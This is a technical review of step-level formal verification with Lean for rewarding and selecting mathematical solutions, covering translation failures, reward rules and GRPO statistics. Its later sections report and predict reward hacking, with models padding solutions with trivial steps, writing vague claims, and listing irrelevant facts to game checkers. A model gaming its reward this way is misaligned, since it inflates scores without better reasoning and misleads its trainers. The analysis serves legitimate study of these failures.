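A model might try to prove that a²b + b²c + c²a ≤ ab² + bc² + ca² for all real numbers a, b and c by writing "without loss of generality, a ≤ b ≤ c" and reasoning correctly from there. Lean can prove every remaining step, because the right side minus the left equals (b − a)(c − b)(c − a), and no factor is negative under that assumption. But the inequality is false in general, since a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3 make the left side 25 and the right side 23. Both expressions stay the same when a, b and c rotate, but not when two of them swap places, so the model could assume that a is the smallest but not that b ≤ c. Mathlib's wlog tactic requires a proof that the special case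 is enough. A step checker requires that proof only if its translator recognises the phrase "without loss of generality" and states the symmetry claim.

**Modelling** steps express a real situation in mathematics. In the speed example, Lean will prove that (40 + 60) / 2 = 50, but the car's average speed is 48 km/h because it spends longer on the slow half. The false equation for change is harder to deal with. Even the correct equation, that change equals the amount paid minus the cost, comes from knowing how shops work and doesn't follow from anything earlier in the solution. If the translator writes the equation as a hypothesis, Lean does not test it, as with the shirt's discount. If the translator leaves it out, Lean cannot prove even the correct version. The checker needs either a trusted list of such facts or another judge for these steps.

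Mathematical writing normally skips steps. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out that written proofs leave out routine algebra and elementary deductions to stay readable. They also rarely repeat what kind of object each symbol stands for, so a step as simple as "a = b" can depend on definitions from pages earlier. A one-sentence symmetry argument may also need a long formal proof. A weak prover leaves such steps unproved, though a strong one may find its own proof.

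Missing premises are also a problem outside mathematics. *Know Your Limits* compares methods for deciding whether a contract supports a claim. Language models often relied on assumptions that were not in the contract. One method translated the text into logic for an SMT solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together. This method gave more cautious answers because the solver accepted only what followed strictly from the stated premises. In the most accurate method, a language model did the formal reasoning without a solver. Some of the unstated assumptions were presumably reasonable, and a strict checker rejects those too.

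### From steps to whole solutions

Even if only a modest share of steps fail, few solutions can be covered from start to finish. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype tutor that translates a student's proof into Lean. Its test proofs concern basic facts about natural numbers, such as the laws of addition and multiplication. The researchers wrote the proofs themselves, in two styles meant to resemble students' work, and matched each written step to exactly one Lean tactic. This makes the task unusually easy, because the steps in ordinary solutions rarely match Lean tactics one to one.

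GPT-4o mini translated 32.9% of the steps correctly when it worked one step at a time. Given a reference proof in both English and Lean, it translated 56.8% of the steps correctly, but only 18.0% of the correct proofs in full. If errors were independent, a 56.8% success rate per step would give a complete translation of a three-step proof about 18% of the time, and of a ten-step proof less than 1% of the time.

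Translating the whole proof at once did slightly worse on steps, at 51.8%, but better on complete proofs, at 26.7%. For flawed proofs, which the researchers made by deleting a step near the end, translating one step at a time scored higher, at 30.1% compared with 21.9% for the whole proof. The samples are small and the error margins overlap, so neither method is clearly better.

LeanTutor treats every compiler error as the student's mistake, except Lean's message that the proof is unfinished, which is normal partway through. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that an error may instead come from the translation into Lean. A training reward with the same rule would penalise a model for the translator's mistakes.

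Failures also tend to cluster in particular solutions. *StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checked the solutions supplied with GSM8K's grade-school problems, using Llama 3 8B to translate them for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

| Steps verified in a solution | One attempt per step | Up to ten retries per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% of solutions | 50.5% |
| At least half | 14.6% | 38.1% |
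| All | 6.1% | 27.9% |

With retries, about half the solutions had no verified steps, while more than a quarter had every step verified. Only about one in nine had some steps verified but fewer than half. The method may contribute to this pattern, because each translation builds on the steps already verified. An average coverage rate would hide the split. A reward based on these verdicts would give no information about the half with no verified steps.

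The low numbers partly reflect a small translator and the choice to use only Isabelle's basic library. They also depend on how the solutions are written. Hu and colleagues took 100 number theory problems from MATH and lightly edited the solutions by hand so that each sentence suited the checker. The mathematics stayed the same, but the number of solutions with every step verified rose from 6 to 12. A model in training could learn to write in a style that is easier to check.

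### What stronger tools have changed

Better translators have raised the share of problems that Lean can check. When Bourigault and colleagues replaced their 7B translator with one specialised for proving, the share of MATH problems with a proved answer rose from 28% to 79%. The hand check that found 43% of proofs faithful was done on the earlier translator's output, so it doesn't show how many of the new proofs are faithful.

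*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced a Lean proof for all 93 problems in three recent competitions, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. It did this with each of four models as the problem solver. The smallest, K2-Horizon-7B, answered only 74% of the problems correctly by itself.

Magenta begins with a solver's written solution and answer. A translator writes a Lean statement that the problem has this answer, and a judge (another language model) checks whether the statement matches the problem. A prover then tries to prove the statement, using the written solution as a plan. If the proof fails, the judge determines whether the fault lies in the Lean code or in the mathematics. The prover tries again if the code is at fault, and the solver writes a new solution if the mathematics is at fault. On AIME 2026, K2-Horizon-7B needed five of these corrections on average, and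 a larger model with 375 billion parameters needed two.

The 100% result therefore does not measure step coverage. Lean certifies the final answer, and the prover does not have to follow the written solution line by line. Magenta may also have discarded several flawed solutions along the way. A reward for reasoning has to score whatever solution the model wrote, including one that Magenta would discard.

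The result still depends on the judge that compares the statement with the problem. Leang and colleagues tested this on AIME 2026 by accepting the first statement that compiled, whether or not it was faithful:

| | Problems with a Lean proof | Proofs of the right answer | Proofs of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the judge | 19 of 30 | 19 | 0 |
| Without the judge | 11 of 30 | 6 | 5 |

Without the judge, nearly half the proofs certified a wrong answer. Lean had checked those proofs correctly, so the statements must have differed from the problems. The total number of proofs also fell, probably because many unfaithful statements are false and so can't be proved. The sample is small, and a right answer doesn't guarantee a faithful statement, so the zero in the top row doesn't mean the judge is perfect.

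A translator may also need many attempts to write a faithful statement. The one in this test, a 32B model from the Goedel project, produced an acceptable statement on the first attempt for about 42% of AIME 2026 problems and needed about 120 attempts to cover them all. GPT-5.6-Sol managed about 66% on the first attempt and covered every problem within six. These are statements of whole problems, and a step checker would need a statement for nearly every line of a solution.

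Magenta also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with K2-Horizon-7B. Leang and colleagues noticed that the written explanations for these problems did not fully match the formal proofs. They added a final judge that compares the two and reports an incomplete proof when they do not support the same conclusion. Its feedback led to more complete explanations, but a language model again makes the comparison, and Lean does not check it.

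## Turning verdicts into a reward, and what each rule does with unchecked steps

Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards, so developers have to choose a rule for converting Lean's verdicts into numbers. The rules differ most in how they treat unchecked steps, those that Lean has neither proved nor refuted.

A correct solution might have ten steps, of which Lean proves six. Steps 1 and 10 have nothing to check, because step 1 only introduces notation and step 10 only restates the answer. The prover finds no proof for step 5, and the translator produces no valid statement for step 8. In a flawed ten-step solution, by comparison, Lean might prove the first nine steps and refute the last.

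In the formulas, n is the number of steps and m is the number with a compiled Lean statement. The value p_t is 1 if Lean proved step t and 0 otherwise. The position of the first failure is k, where a failure is a refuted, unproved or unformalised step. Steps with nothing to check don't count as failures.

| Rule | Formula | Correct solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps must pass | R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0 | 0 |
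| Fraction of all steps | R = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 6/10 = 0.60 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Fraction of compiled steps | R = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / m | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Everything from the first failure on is wrong | R = (k − 1) / n | 4/10 = 0.40 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| Unchecked steps are neutral | Advantage of step t: +a if proved, −b if refuted, 0 otherwise | Six steps get +a, four get 0 | Nine steps get +a, one gets −b |
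| A PRM scores unchecked steps | R = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n, where s_t is 1 if proved, 0 if refuted, and the PRM's score otherwise | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A small model reads the verdicts | R = f(v₁, …, vₙ), where v_t is the verdict on step t | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |

The PRM row assumes scores of 0.9 for steps 1 and 10, 0.8 for step 8 and 0.4 for step 5.

None of the first four rules ranks the correct solution above the flawed one, and neither does the PRM average. The fractions are higher for the flawed solution because a refuted step lowers them no more than a step that Lean couldn't check. An outcome reward would help if the false last step changed the answer. Another fix is to give zero to any solution with a refuted step, but then a sound solution can get zero because of one bad translation.

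That fix also depends on Lean being able to refute false claims. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports that, on a test of logic questions, Lean's verdicts matched the reference answers for 99.0% of true cases but only 36.6% of false ones. Those questions count a claim as false when it cannot be derived from the premises, but Lean cannot prove a negation from missing information. One proposed remedy is to use Lean only to reward true claims and leave false ones to another program.

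The score also depends on the denominator. Leaving out the two steps with nothing to check gives 6/8, or 0.75. Counting only compiled steps can raise the score further, but it ignores failed translations, so a solution with nine untranslatable steps and one correct sum would score 1/1.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* describes the strictest of these rules, which gives a reward of 1 only when every step passes. Liu and colleagues use the most flexible one, training a small model on the sequence of verdicts. Such a model could learn that one unproved step among many proved ones is usually harmless. But if its training labels come from final answers, it will also treat solutions whose errors cancel out as good examples.

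### How small failure rates compound

Requiring every step to pass is much harder on long solutions. If each correct step passes with probability q, independently of the others, a correct solution with n steps passes with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps pass}) = q^n$$

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight rollouts, all of them correct. The chance that none passes is (1 − qⁿ)⁸.

| Pass rate per correct step | Steps | A correct solution passes | None of the eight passes |
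|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 60% | 0.07% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 13% | 33% |
| 0.81 | 10 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.57 | 10 | 0.4% | 97% |

The last two rates are the upper and lower bounds on the share of checkable steps that Safe proved. Some of the checkable steps were wrong, so Safe probably proved a higher share of the correct ones, and newer tools should do better.

When no rollout passes, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. If exactly one passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each, so training discourages seven correct solutions because of gaps in the checker.

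Real failures aren't independent. When they cluster in particular solutions, as Hu and colleagues found, more solutions pass in full than qⁿ predicts. Failures may also cluster by problem. If a problem depends on a diagram, for example, all eight rollouts are likely to fail, which makes groups with no signal more common.

A group also gives no signal when every rollout passes. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance of identical rewards in a group of size G, where each rollout passes with probability p:

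$$P_{\text{identical}} = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show how much training this can waste. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. By listing every possible request, they could compute exactly which facts each decision depended on. One reward checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every rollout did, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. The explanations' true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, whereas training on the exact reward raised it to 0.871.

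Groups in which every attempt fails may be especially harmful. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with such groups during training and the model's relative test performance. The correlation doesn't show that the failed groups caused the poor performance, because a weaker model also fails more problems.

### What to do when nothing passes

A trainer can discard these groups and sample other problems, but that removes the problems the checker handles worst. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a fallback that uses a learned PRM only when every rollout in the group has scored zero:

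$$A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}, \qquad c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the PRM's score for step k of rollout i, and S_i is the number of steps in that rollout. c_{i,j} is the sum of the scores from step j to the end, which the algorithm compares with the average over all steps in the group. If the PRM's scores are all positive, early steps in long solutions have larger sums, which could encourage longer solutions.

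Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, deal with the same problem at the level of final answers. Their method needs no known answers. It takes the most common answer among the rollouts and asks Lean to verify it. If Lean succeeds, the rollouts with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If the check is inconclusive, giving everyone zero would stall training, and rewarding the majority could reinforce a shared mistake. The fallback therefore penalises the majority answer and divides the reward among the others:

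$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar{u}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer} \end{cases}$$

The majority's share of the group is α, and c sets the size of the penalty. For a rollout outside the majority, z_i is the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and ū is the average of these shares. Suppose five rollouts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. With c = 1, the reward is about −0.23 for each rollout that answers 12, +0.49 for each that answers 15 and +0.18 for the one that answers 20. The rewards of all eight rollouts add up to zero.

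If 12 was right but Lean failed to prove it, this fallback pushes the model towards wrong answers. It treats a failed proof as evidence against an answer, which is reasonable only when Lean can usually prove correct answers. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that their models did about as well on first attempts as models trained with known answers.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a simple estimate of how much an unreliable checker weakens training. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad solutions that it rewards and ρ⁻ the share of good ones that it rejects. If these errors are random, they scale the learning signal by

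$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

For the 40-step solutions above, ρ⁻ is about 0.87. Even if no bad solution passes, only 13% of the signal remains.

Lean's failures are systematic. They depend on the subject, the method and the wording, so a model can learn to seek or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck, 2026) compared systematic errors on arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting some wrong ones could make training level off early or collapse. On this evidence, withholding credit from a sound step is safer than crediting a bad one. However, Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on grade-school problems in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances.

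Apart from the effects that named experiments observed, the incentives in the rest of this analysis are predictions from the reward formulas.

### Zero credit favours work that is easy to formalise

If unchecked steps earn nothing, the model earns more by writing steps the translator can handle. Suppose two rollouts solve a geometry problem correctly, one with coordinates and the other with similar triangles. The coordinate solution earns more because it consists of equations that Lean can readily check. The model would gradually stop using similar triangles, even where that method is shorter or explains more.

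GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't directly reward algebra over geometry. But if most groups on geometry problems contain no passing solution, the model learns little from them. Training could affect wording more directly, since the light edits by Hu and colleagues doubled the number of solutions that passed in full. If a model learned to make such edits itself, some would make its reasoning clearer, while others would only make it easier for the translator to handle.

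One remedy is to exempt steps that have nothing to check, but the model may then learn to make real claims look like comments. Another is to compare each step's result with the usual pass rate for its subject, so that a proved geometry step earns more reward than a proved arithmetic step. Estimating those rates requires correct solutions in every subject.

The all-must-pass rule also favours fewer, larger steps. If q is 0.95 and the model merges ten steps into two that are each just as likely to pass, its chance of full credit rises from 60% to 90%. A strong prover makes this worse by filling in the reasoning the model skipped. Splitting large steps into single inferences, as FaithSieve does, reduces the problem, but every extra inference needs its own translation and gives the checker another chance to fail.

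### Neutral treatment favours vague claims

A zero advantage avoids punishing a model for Lean's limitations, but it also gives the model a safe option whenever it is unsure. Suppose a precise claim is true with probability p. It earns a if true and loses b if false, while a vague version earns 0. If Lean always reaches the right verdict, the vague version is the better bet when

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

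With equal rewards and penalties, the model earns more on average by being vague about any claim it thinks is less than 50% likely to be true. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold rises to 75%. Harsher penalties therefore encourage vagueness, and so does incomplete coverage. If the reward and penalty are equal and Lean refutes every false claim but proves only half of the true ones, the threshold is 67%.

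In a written proof, the model might replace a difficult case with "the remaining cases are similar." If the translator finds nothing to formalise, the step goes unchecked. In loosely parallel work on factual writing, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training models to raise the share of their claims that are correct tends to make answers shorter and less detailed.

A small penalty for each unchecked step would discourage vagueness, but it would also penalize honest steps that Lean can't check. As the penalty grows, the rule becomes more like giving unchecked steps no credit. A second judge could look for evasive steps instead, but its errors would affect the reward.

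### Fractions favour padding

Adding five trivial steps that Lean proves at once, such as 2 + 2 = 4, raises the ten-step example's score from 6/10 to 11/15, or 0.73.

GRPO can turn this small gain into a strong incentive because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the difference in scale. If only one rollout in a group of four is padded, the rewards are 0.73, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. The padded solution then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the padded solution had been the only correct one.

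Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw a model do this in training. Their checker was a learned PRM rather than Lean, and one of their rewards depended partly on the fraction of steps that it marked correct:

$$R = 0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot \text{overall verdict}$$

The overall verdict was 1 if the PRM accepted the solution and 0 if it didn't, and badly formatted solutions got no reward. The model began to split simple operations into many small ones. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later. This reward performed worst of the four the team compared.

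Another of their rewards had the opposite problem. It divided each step's score by the number of steps, so the model put its whole solution into a single step. Their best results came from a rule that resembles neutral treatment. It sets a step's advantage to zero when the step is correct but the solution has a negative advantage, or when the step is wrong but the solution has a positive one. Solutions still grew longer under this rule when there was no penalty for extra steps.

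Padding also appears outside mathematics. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them were relevant. The model learned to list extra facts, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its measured reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study of factual writing, found that reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

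A penalty for each step discourages padding, but it also discourages careful explanation. Using the lowest step score instead of an average removes the benefit of adding easy steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends this for learned PRMs. In the PRM row of the opening table, the lowest score is 0.4 for the correct solution and 0 for the flawed one, so this change also ranks the correct solution higher. But one mistaken low score then determines the whole result.

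Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, tackle padding by rewarding only steps that add information. Their models solve logic puzzles and write each deduction both in English and in a formal language, so a solver can check it. A deduction counts as novel if it meets four conditions:

- It follows from the puzzle's clues and rules.
- It doesn't follow from the rules alone.
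- It doesn't follow from the rules and the earlier accepted deductions, without the clues.
- It isn't equivalent to one of the clues.

The novelty requirement excludes repetition and statements that are true in every puzzle. The full reward, which also penalises contradictions and checks consistency with the final answer, beat the strongest outcome-only baseline by up to 15.4 percentage points on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

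The definition would work badly for ordinary algebra. From 7 − 2x = 1, a solution might derive −2x = −6 and then x = 3. Both lines are equivalent to the original equation, so neither counts as novel. A version for mathematics would have to measure whether a step makes the problem easier, which is harder to define. Lean also can't generally show that one statement doesn't follow from others, because a proof search can fail even when a proof exists.

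*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different restriction, giving credit for a right answer only to the steps the answer depends on. Irrelevant sums then get none of that credit, but the model has to declare which earlier facts each step uses.

### A learned score for unchecked steps

Using a PRM for unchecked steps gives every step a score, including diagrams and symmetry arguments. But Lean then protects the reward only on steps it can check, so a model can still gain reward by writing uncheckable steps that the PRM scores highly.

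*Stop Summation* reports a related failure with a PRM alone. When training summed the step rewards, the model wrote more steps of general "thinking" and fewer that made progress on the solution. The "thinking" steps often make no mathematical claim, so a combined system would send many of them to the PRM.

Combining the two kinds of score can also destabilise training. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that simply mixing rule-based verdicts with a reward model's scores often did so. One safeguard would be to confine the PRM's scores to a middle range, say 0.3 to 0.7, so that an unchecked step never scores higher than a proved step or lower than a refuted one. This limits the damage from a wrong PRM score, but it also discards information when the PRM's very high or very low scores are correct.

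### Rewarding Lean tactics directly

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), the models receive a theorem in Lean and write the proof in Lean, so every step is already a formal command and needs no translation. This makes it possible to measure what step-by-step credit adds when there are no translation errors.

Lean reports whether the whole proof works and which tactics produce errors. Kim and Yun give each tactic a score φ:

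$$\varphi = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the whole proof succeeds} \\ -0.05 & \text{if it fails, for tactics before the first error} \\ -0.10 & \text{if it fails, for the first error and everything after it} \end{cases}$$

They call the last part first-error propagation. The model writes its proof from start to finish, so everything after an error builds on a proof that is already wrong. The same rule is riskier for written solutions, where an unproved step may still be correct. In the ten-step example, the rule denies credit to steps 6, 7 and 9 even though Lean proved them.

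Each token then gets an advantage with two parts:

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{first token of a tactic}] \cdot (\varphi - \bar{g})$$

The first part is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole proof. The second applies only to the first token of each tactic. Here ḡ is the share of proofs in the group that succeed. Kim and Yun chose the first token because it usually names the tactic, such as intro or apply, and so determines what happens next.

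Suppose one proof in a group of four succeeds, so that ḡ is 0.25. These are the resulting advantages:

| Token | Successful proof | Failed proof, before the error | Failed proof, from the error on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic | +2.48 | −0.88 | −0.93 |
| Any other token | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

A valid tactic in a failed proof therefore still gets a negative advantage, only slightly less negative than that of a tactic with an error. The difference matters more when all four proofs fail. The outcome part is then zero, so the model would learn nothing from this group under ordinary GRPO, but here tactics before the error still get −0.05 and later ones −0.10.

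Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers on 10,000 theorems, using groups of four proofs. They tested them on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. The figures are the percentage of problems for which Lean accepted at least one of 32 or 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Attempts | Before this training | Outcome reward only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
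|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards improved on the outcome reward in seven of the eight comparisons. The average gain across all eight was 0.9 percentage points. The reported standard deviations are as large as one point, so most of the individual differences are weak evidence, but their consistent direction is more convincing.

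Scores also depended on the details of the rule. On miniF2F with 64 attempts, STP-Lean scored 59.2% with the full method. Giving the tactic advantage to every token reduced this to 57.8%, and removing first-error propagation reduced it to 58.2%. Tactic rewards alone gave 56.8%, about the same as before training. On ProofNet with 32 attempts, however, tactic rewards alone raised STP-Lean's score from 17.2% to 18.3%. Kim and Yun report consistent gains only when they combined tactic rewards with a reward for finishing the proof.

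Step checks may help more with written mathematics than they did in this experiment, where the outcome reward was already reliable because Lean accepts a complete proof only if all of it is valid. An outcome reward for a written solution also accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, so step checks would have more errors to correct. Errors in translating the steps into Lean would offset some of that advantage.

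Even exact verdicts on every tactic don't show whether a proof attempt is likely to work. Kim and Yun describe a failed attempt at a 2019 olympiad problem about an unknown function f on the integers. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results and called omega. Because omega handles linear arithmetic, not claims about every possible f, it failed and received the larger penalty. Lean had accepted all the substitutions, so they received only the smaller penalty, although the approach had little chance of working.

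## Using step checks to choose among finished solutions

Developers can also use step checks without any training, by sampling several solutions to a problem and using the verdicts to choose which answer to return. A model trained with the verdicts as a reward can learn to exploit the checker, but here the solver gets no feedback, so it can't adapt its writing. This makes selection a fairly clean test of whether the verdicts carry information about correctness.

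### Voting among verified solutions

An early system of this kind, described in *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024), used the proof assistant Isabelle. It sampled 64 solutions per problem from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical and scientific text. For each solution, a language model wrote a formal statement that the problem has that solution's answer, then turned the written steps into an outline of a proof. Isabelle's automatic provers filled in the details where they could. The system returned the most common answer among the solutions that passed, or the most common answer overall if none did.

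One problem asks how many dromedaries are in a herd of two-humped camels and one-humped dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps in total. Minerva's most common answer was wrong. But the problem becomes two short equations in Isabelle, and the correct answer, 56, follows from them.

Each solution got ten translation attempts and passed if any of them led to a proof, so one bad translation could let a wrong answer pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore discarded statements with contradictory hypotheses and asked the language model whether each remaining statement matched the problem. Without the second filter, accuracy on prealgebra fell from 61.0% to 58.4%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

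| Percentage of problems solved | Majority vote | Verified vote, Minerva translates | Verified vote, GPT-3.5 writes the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.2 | 71.4 | 79.4 |
| MATH, number theory | 23.7 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| MATH, algebra | 60.8 | 61.8 | 63.2 |
| MATH, prealgebra | 59.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| MultiArith (simple word problems) | 96.6 | 98.8 | 99.0 |

The team left out geometry and probability, which Isabelle supports poorly.

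Much of the gain came from checking answers rather than steps. When Minerva translated the number theory problems but the system didn't use the written steps, it still solved 29.2% of them, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over majority voting. The steps matter when the prover can't prove the answer without them. In one problem, two numbers have least common multiple 3720 and greatest common divisor 8, and one of them is 120. Isabelle couldn't prove directly that the other is 248, but it succeeded using the solution's first step, that the product of the two numbers equals 3720 × 8.

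Stronger solvers benefited less. On GSM8K, the verified vote raised the smallest Minerva model from 27.7% to 48.4%, but the largest only from 75.6% to 78.8%. The same mid-sized Minerva model did the translation for both, so the small solver may have gained partly because a larger model translated its problems.

In a later paper, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving*, Zhou and Zhang (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 check every step with the help of SymPy and Z3, an SMT solver. Given eight candidate solutions, their system picks one in which every step passes. With Qwen2.5-14B as the solver, it scored 88.7% on MATH-500 (a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH), compared with 83.7% for majority voting. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 87.6% by reading the solutions without the tools, so most of the gain came from the stronger judge. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the solver,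 the full method scored 86.4%, below the 87.1% for majority voting.

Lean can also help select an answer without a vote among the verified ones. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, stopped at the first proof that Lean accepted and returned the answer it proved. They took a majority vote only if Lean accepted no proof. In one test on 630 competition problems, with eight solutions per problem from a very small solver, Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy rose from 52.9% with majority voting to 59.8%. Their prover receives all the candidate answers at once and can write one proof that works for several of them.

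Comparing the answers Lean accepts for a problem exposes some bad translations. One problem asks how many children can share 12 sweets if each gets 4. A faulty translation required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. If a problem has one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two, the translated statement must be wrong. This test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements from open-weight translators. It's harder to apply to individual steps, which don't come with a list of alternative conclusions.

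Voting among verified solutions can pick a wrong answer when few solutions have proofs. If 40 of 64 solutions give the right answer but none of those 40 verifies, a single wrong solution wins if it verifies because its statement was mistranslated into Lean. Bourigault and colleagues warn against treating a missing proof as evidence against an answer.

Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, considered single-attempt proofs too unreliable for choosing among answers. Their system ranks answers by the solver's confidence and returns the first whose Lean statement compiles, without trying to prove it. To save work, it translates one answer into Lean, then edits that statement to fit each of the others. This approach beat translating every answer separately in all 12 comparisons, by up to 23 percentage points. Compilation doesn't test whether an answer is true, so a Lean-based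 selector can become more accurate without checking any more of the mathematics.

### Safe's score for a sequence of verdicts

A verified vote reduces each solution to pass or fail, whereas Safe scores the whole sequence of verdicts.

Liu and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem and gave every step one of Safe's four verdicts: nothing to check, not formalised, proved, or proof failed. They then fed the verdicts to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time. It has two layers with 64 units each. It never receives the problem, the written steps or the Lean code. A solution might reach it simply as "nothing to check, proved, proved, proof failed, proved". After the last verdict, the network computes a score:

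$$s = \sigma(W h_n + b)$$

Here h_n is the network's internal state after all n verdicts, W and b are learned values, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The training labels record whether each solution's final answer was right. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems were enough for training, compared with the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K.

Safe multiplies this score by the score from an existing PRM, with a weight that sets their relative influence. Because the scores are multiplied, a low score from either model can rule out a solution that the other rates highly. With equal weights, a solution that the PRM rates 0.9 and the LSTM rates 0.2 gets 0.18, well below the 0.42 for a solution rated 0.7 and 0.6.

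The experiment covered four solvers and three datasets, including CollegeMath, a set of university-level problems. The figures are the percentages of problems for which each method chose a correct answer. The last column shows how often at least one of the five solutions was correct, which is the highest score any selector could achieve.

| Solver and dataset | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd PRM | Verdicts alone | Verdicts and PRM | Any of the five |
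|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 50.5 | 58.1 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.8 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CollegeMath | 54.3 | 58.3 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 | 24.8 | 34.7 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.7 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, CollegeMath | 29.6 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 43.4 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH-500 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |
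| DeepSeek-Math 7B, GSM8K | 81.7 | 87.1 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, CollegeMath | 48.7 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 55.4 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o, CollegeMath | 73.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 81.5 |

Selecting by the verdicts alone always beat majority voting for the three smaller solvers but never for GPT-4o. A single solution from Llama 3.1 was right on 49.1% of MATH-500 problems. Selecting among its solutions by verdicts raised that by 6 points, and combining the verdicts with the PRM raised it by 10.9, about half of the 21.7 points a perfect selector would gain.

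Lean's verdicts may not account for all of the LSTM's success. The length of the verdict sequence also reveals how many steps a solution has, and long solutions may be wrong more often. Comparing the LSTM with a version that receives only the number of steps would show how much the verdicts themselves contribute.

### What the verdicts add, and what they cost

The combined score beat every single scorer in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It led the Math-Shepherd PRM by about 1.2 points on average. But combining two different scorers often helps, even when neither uses Lean.

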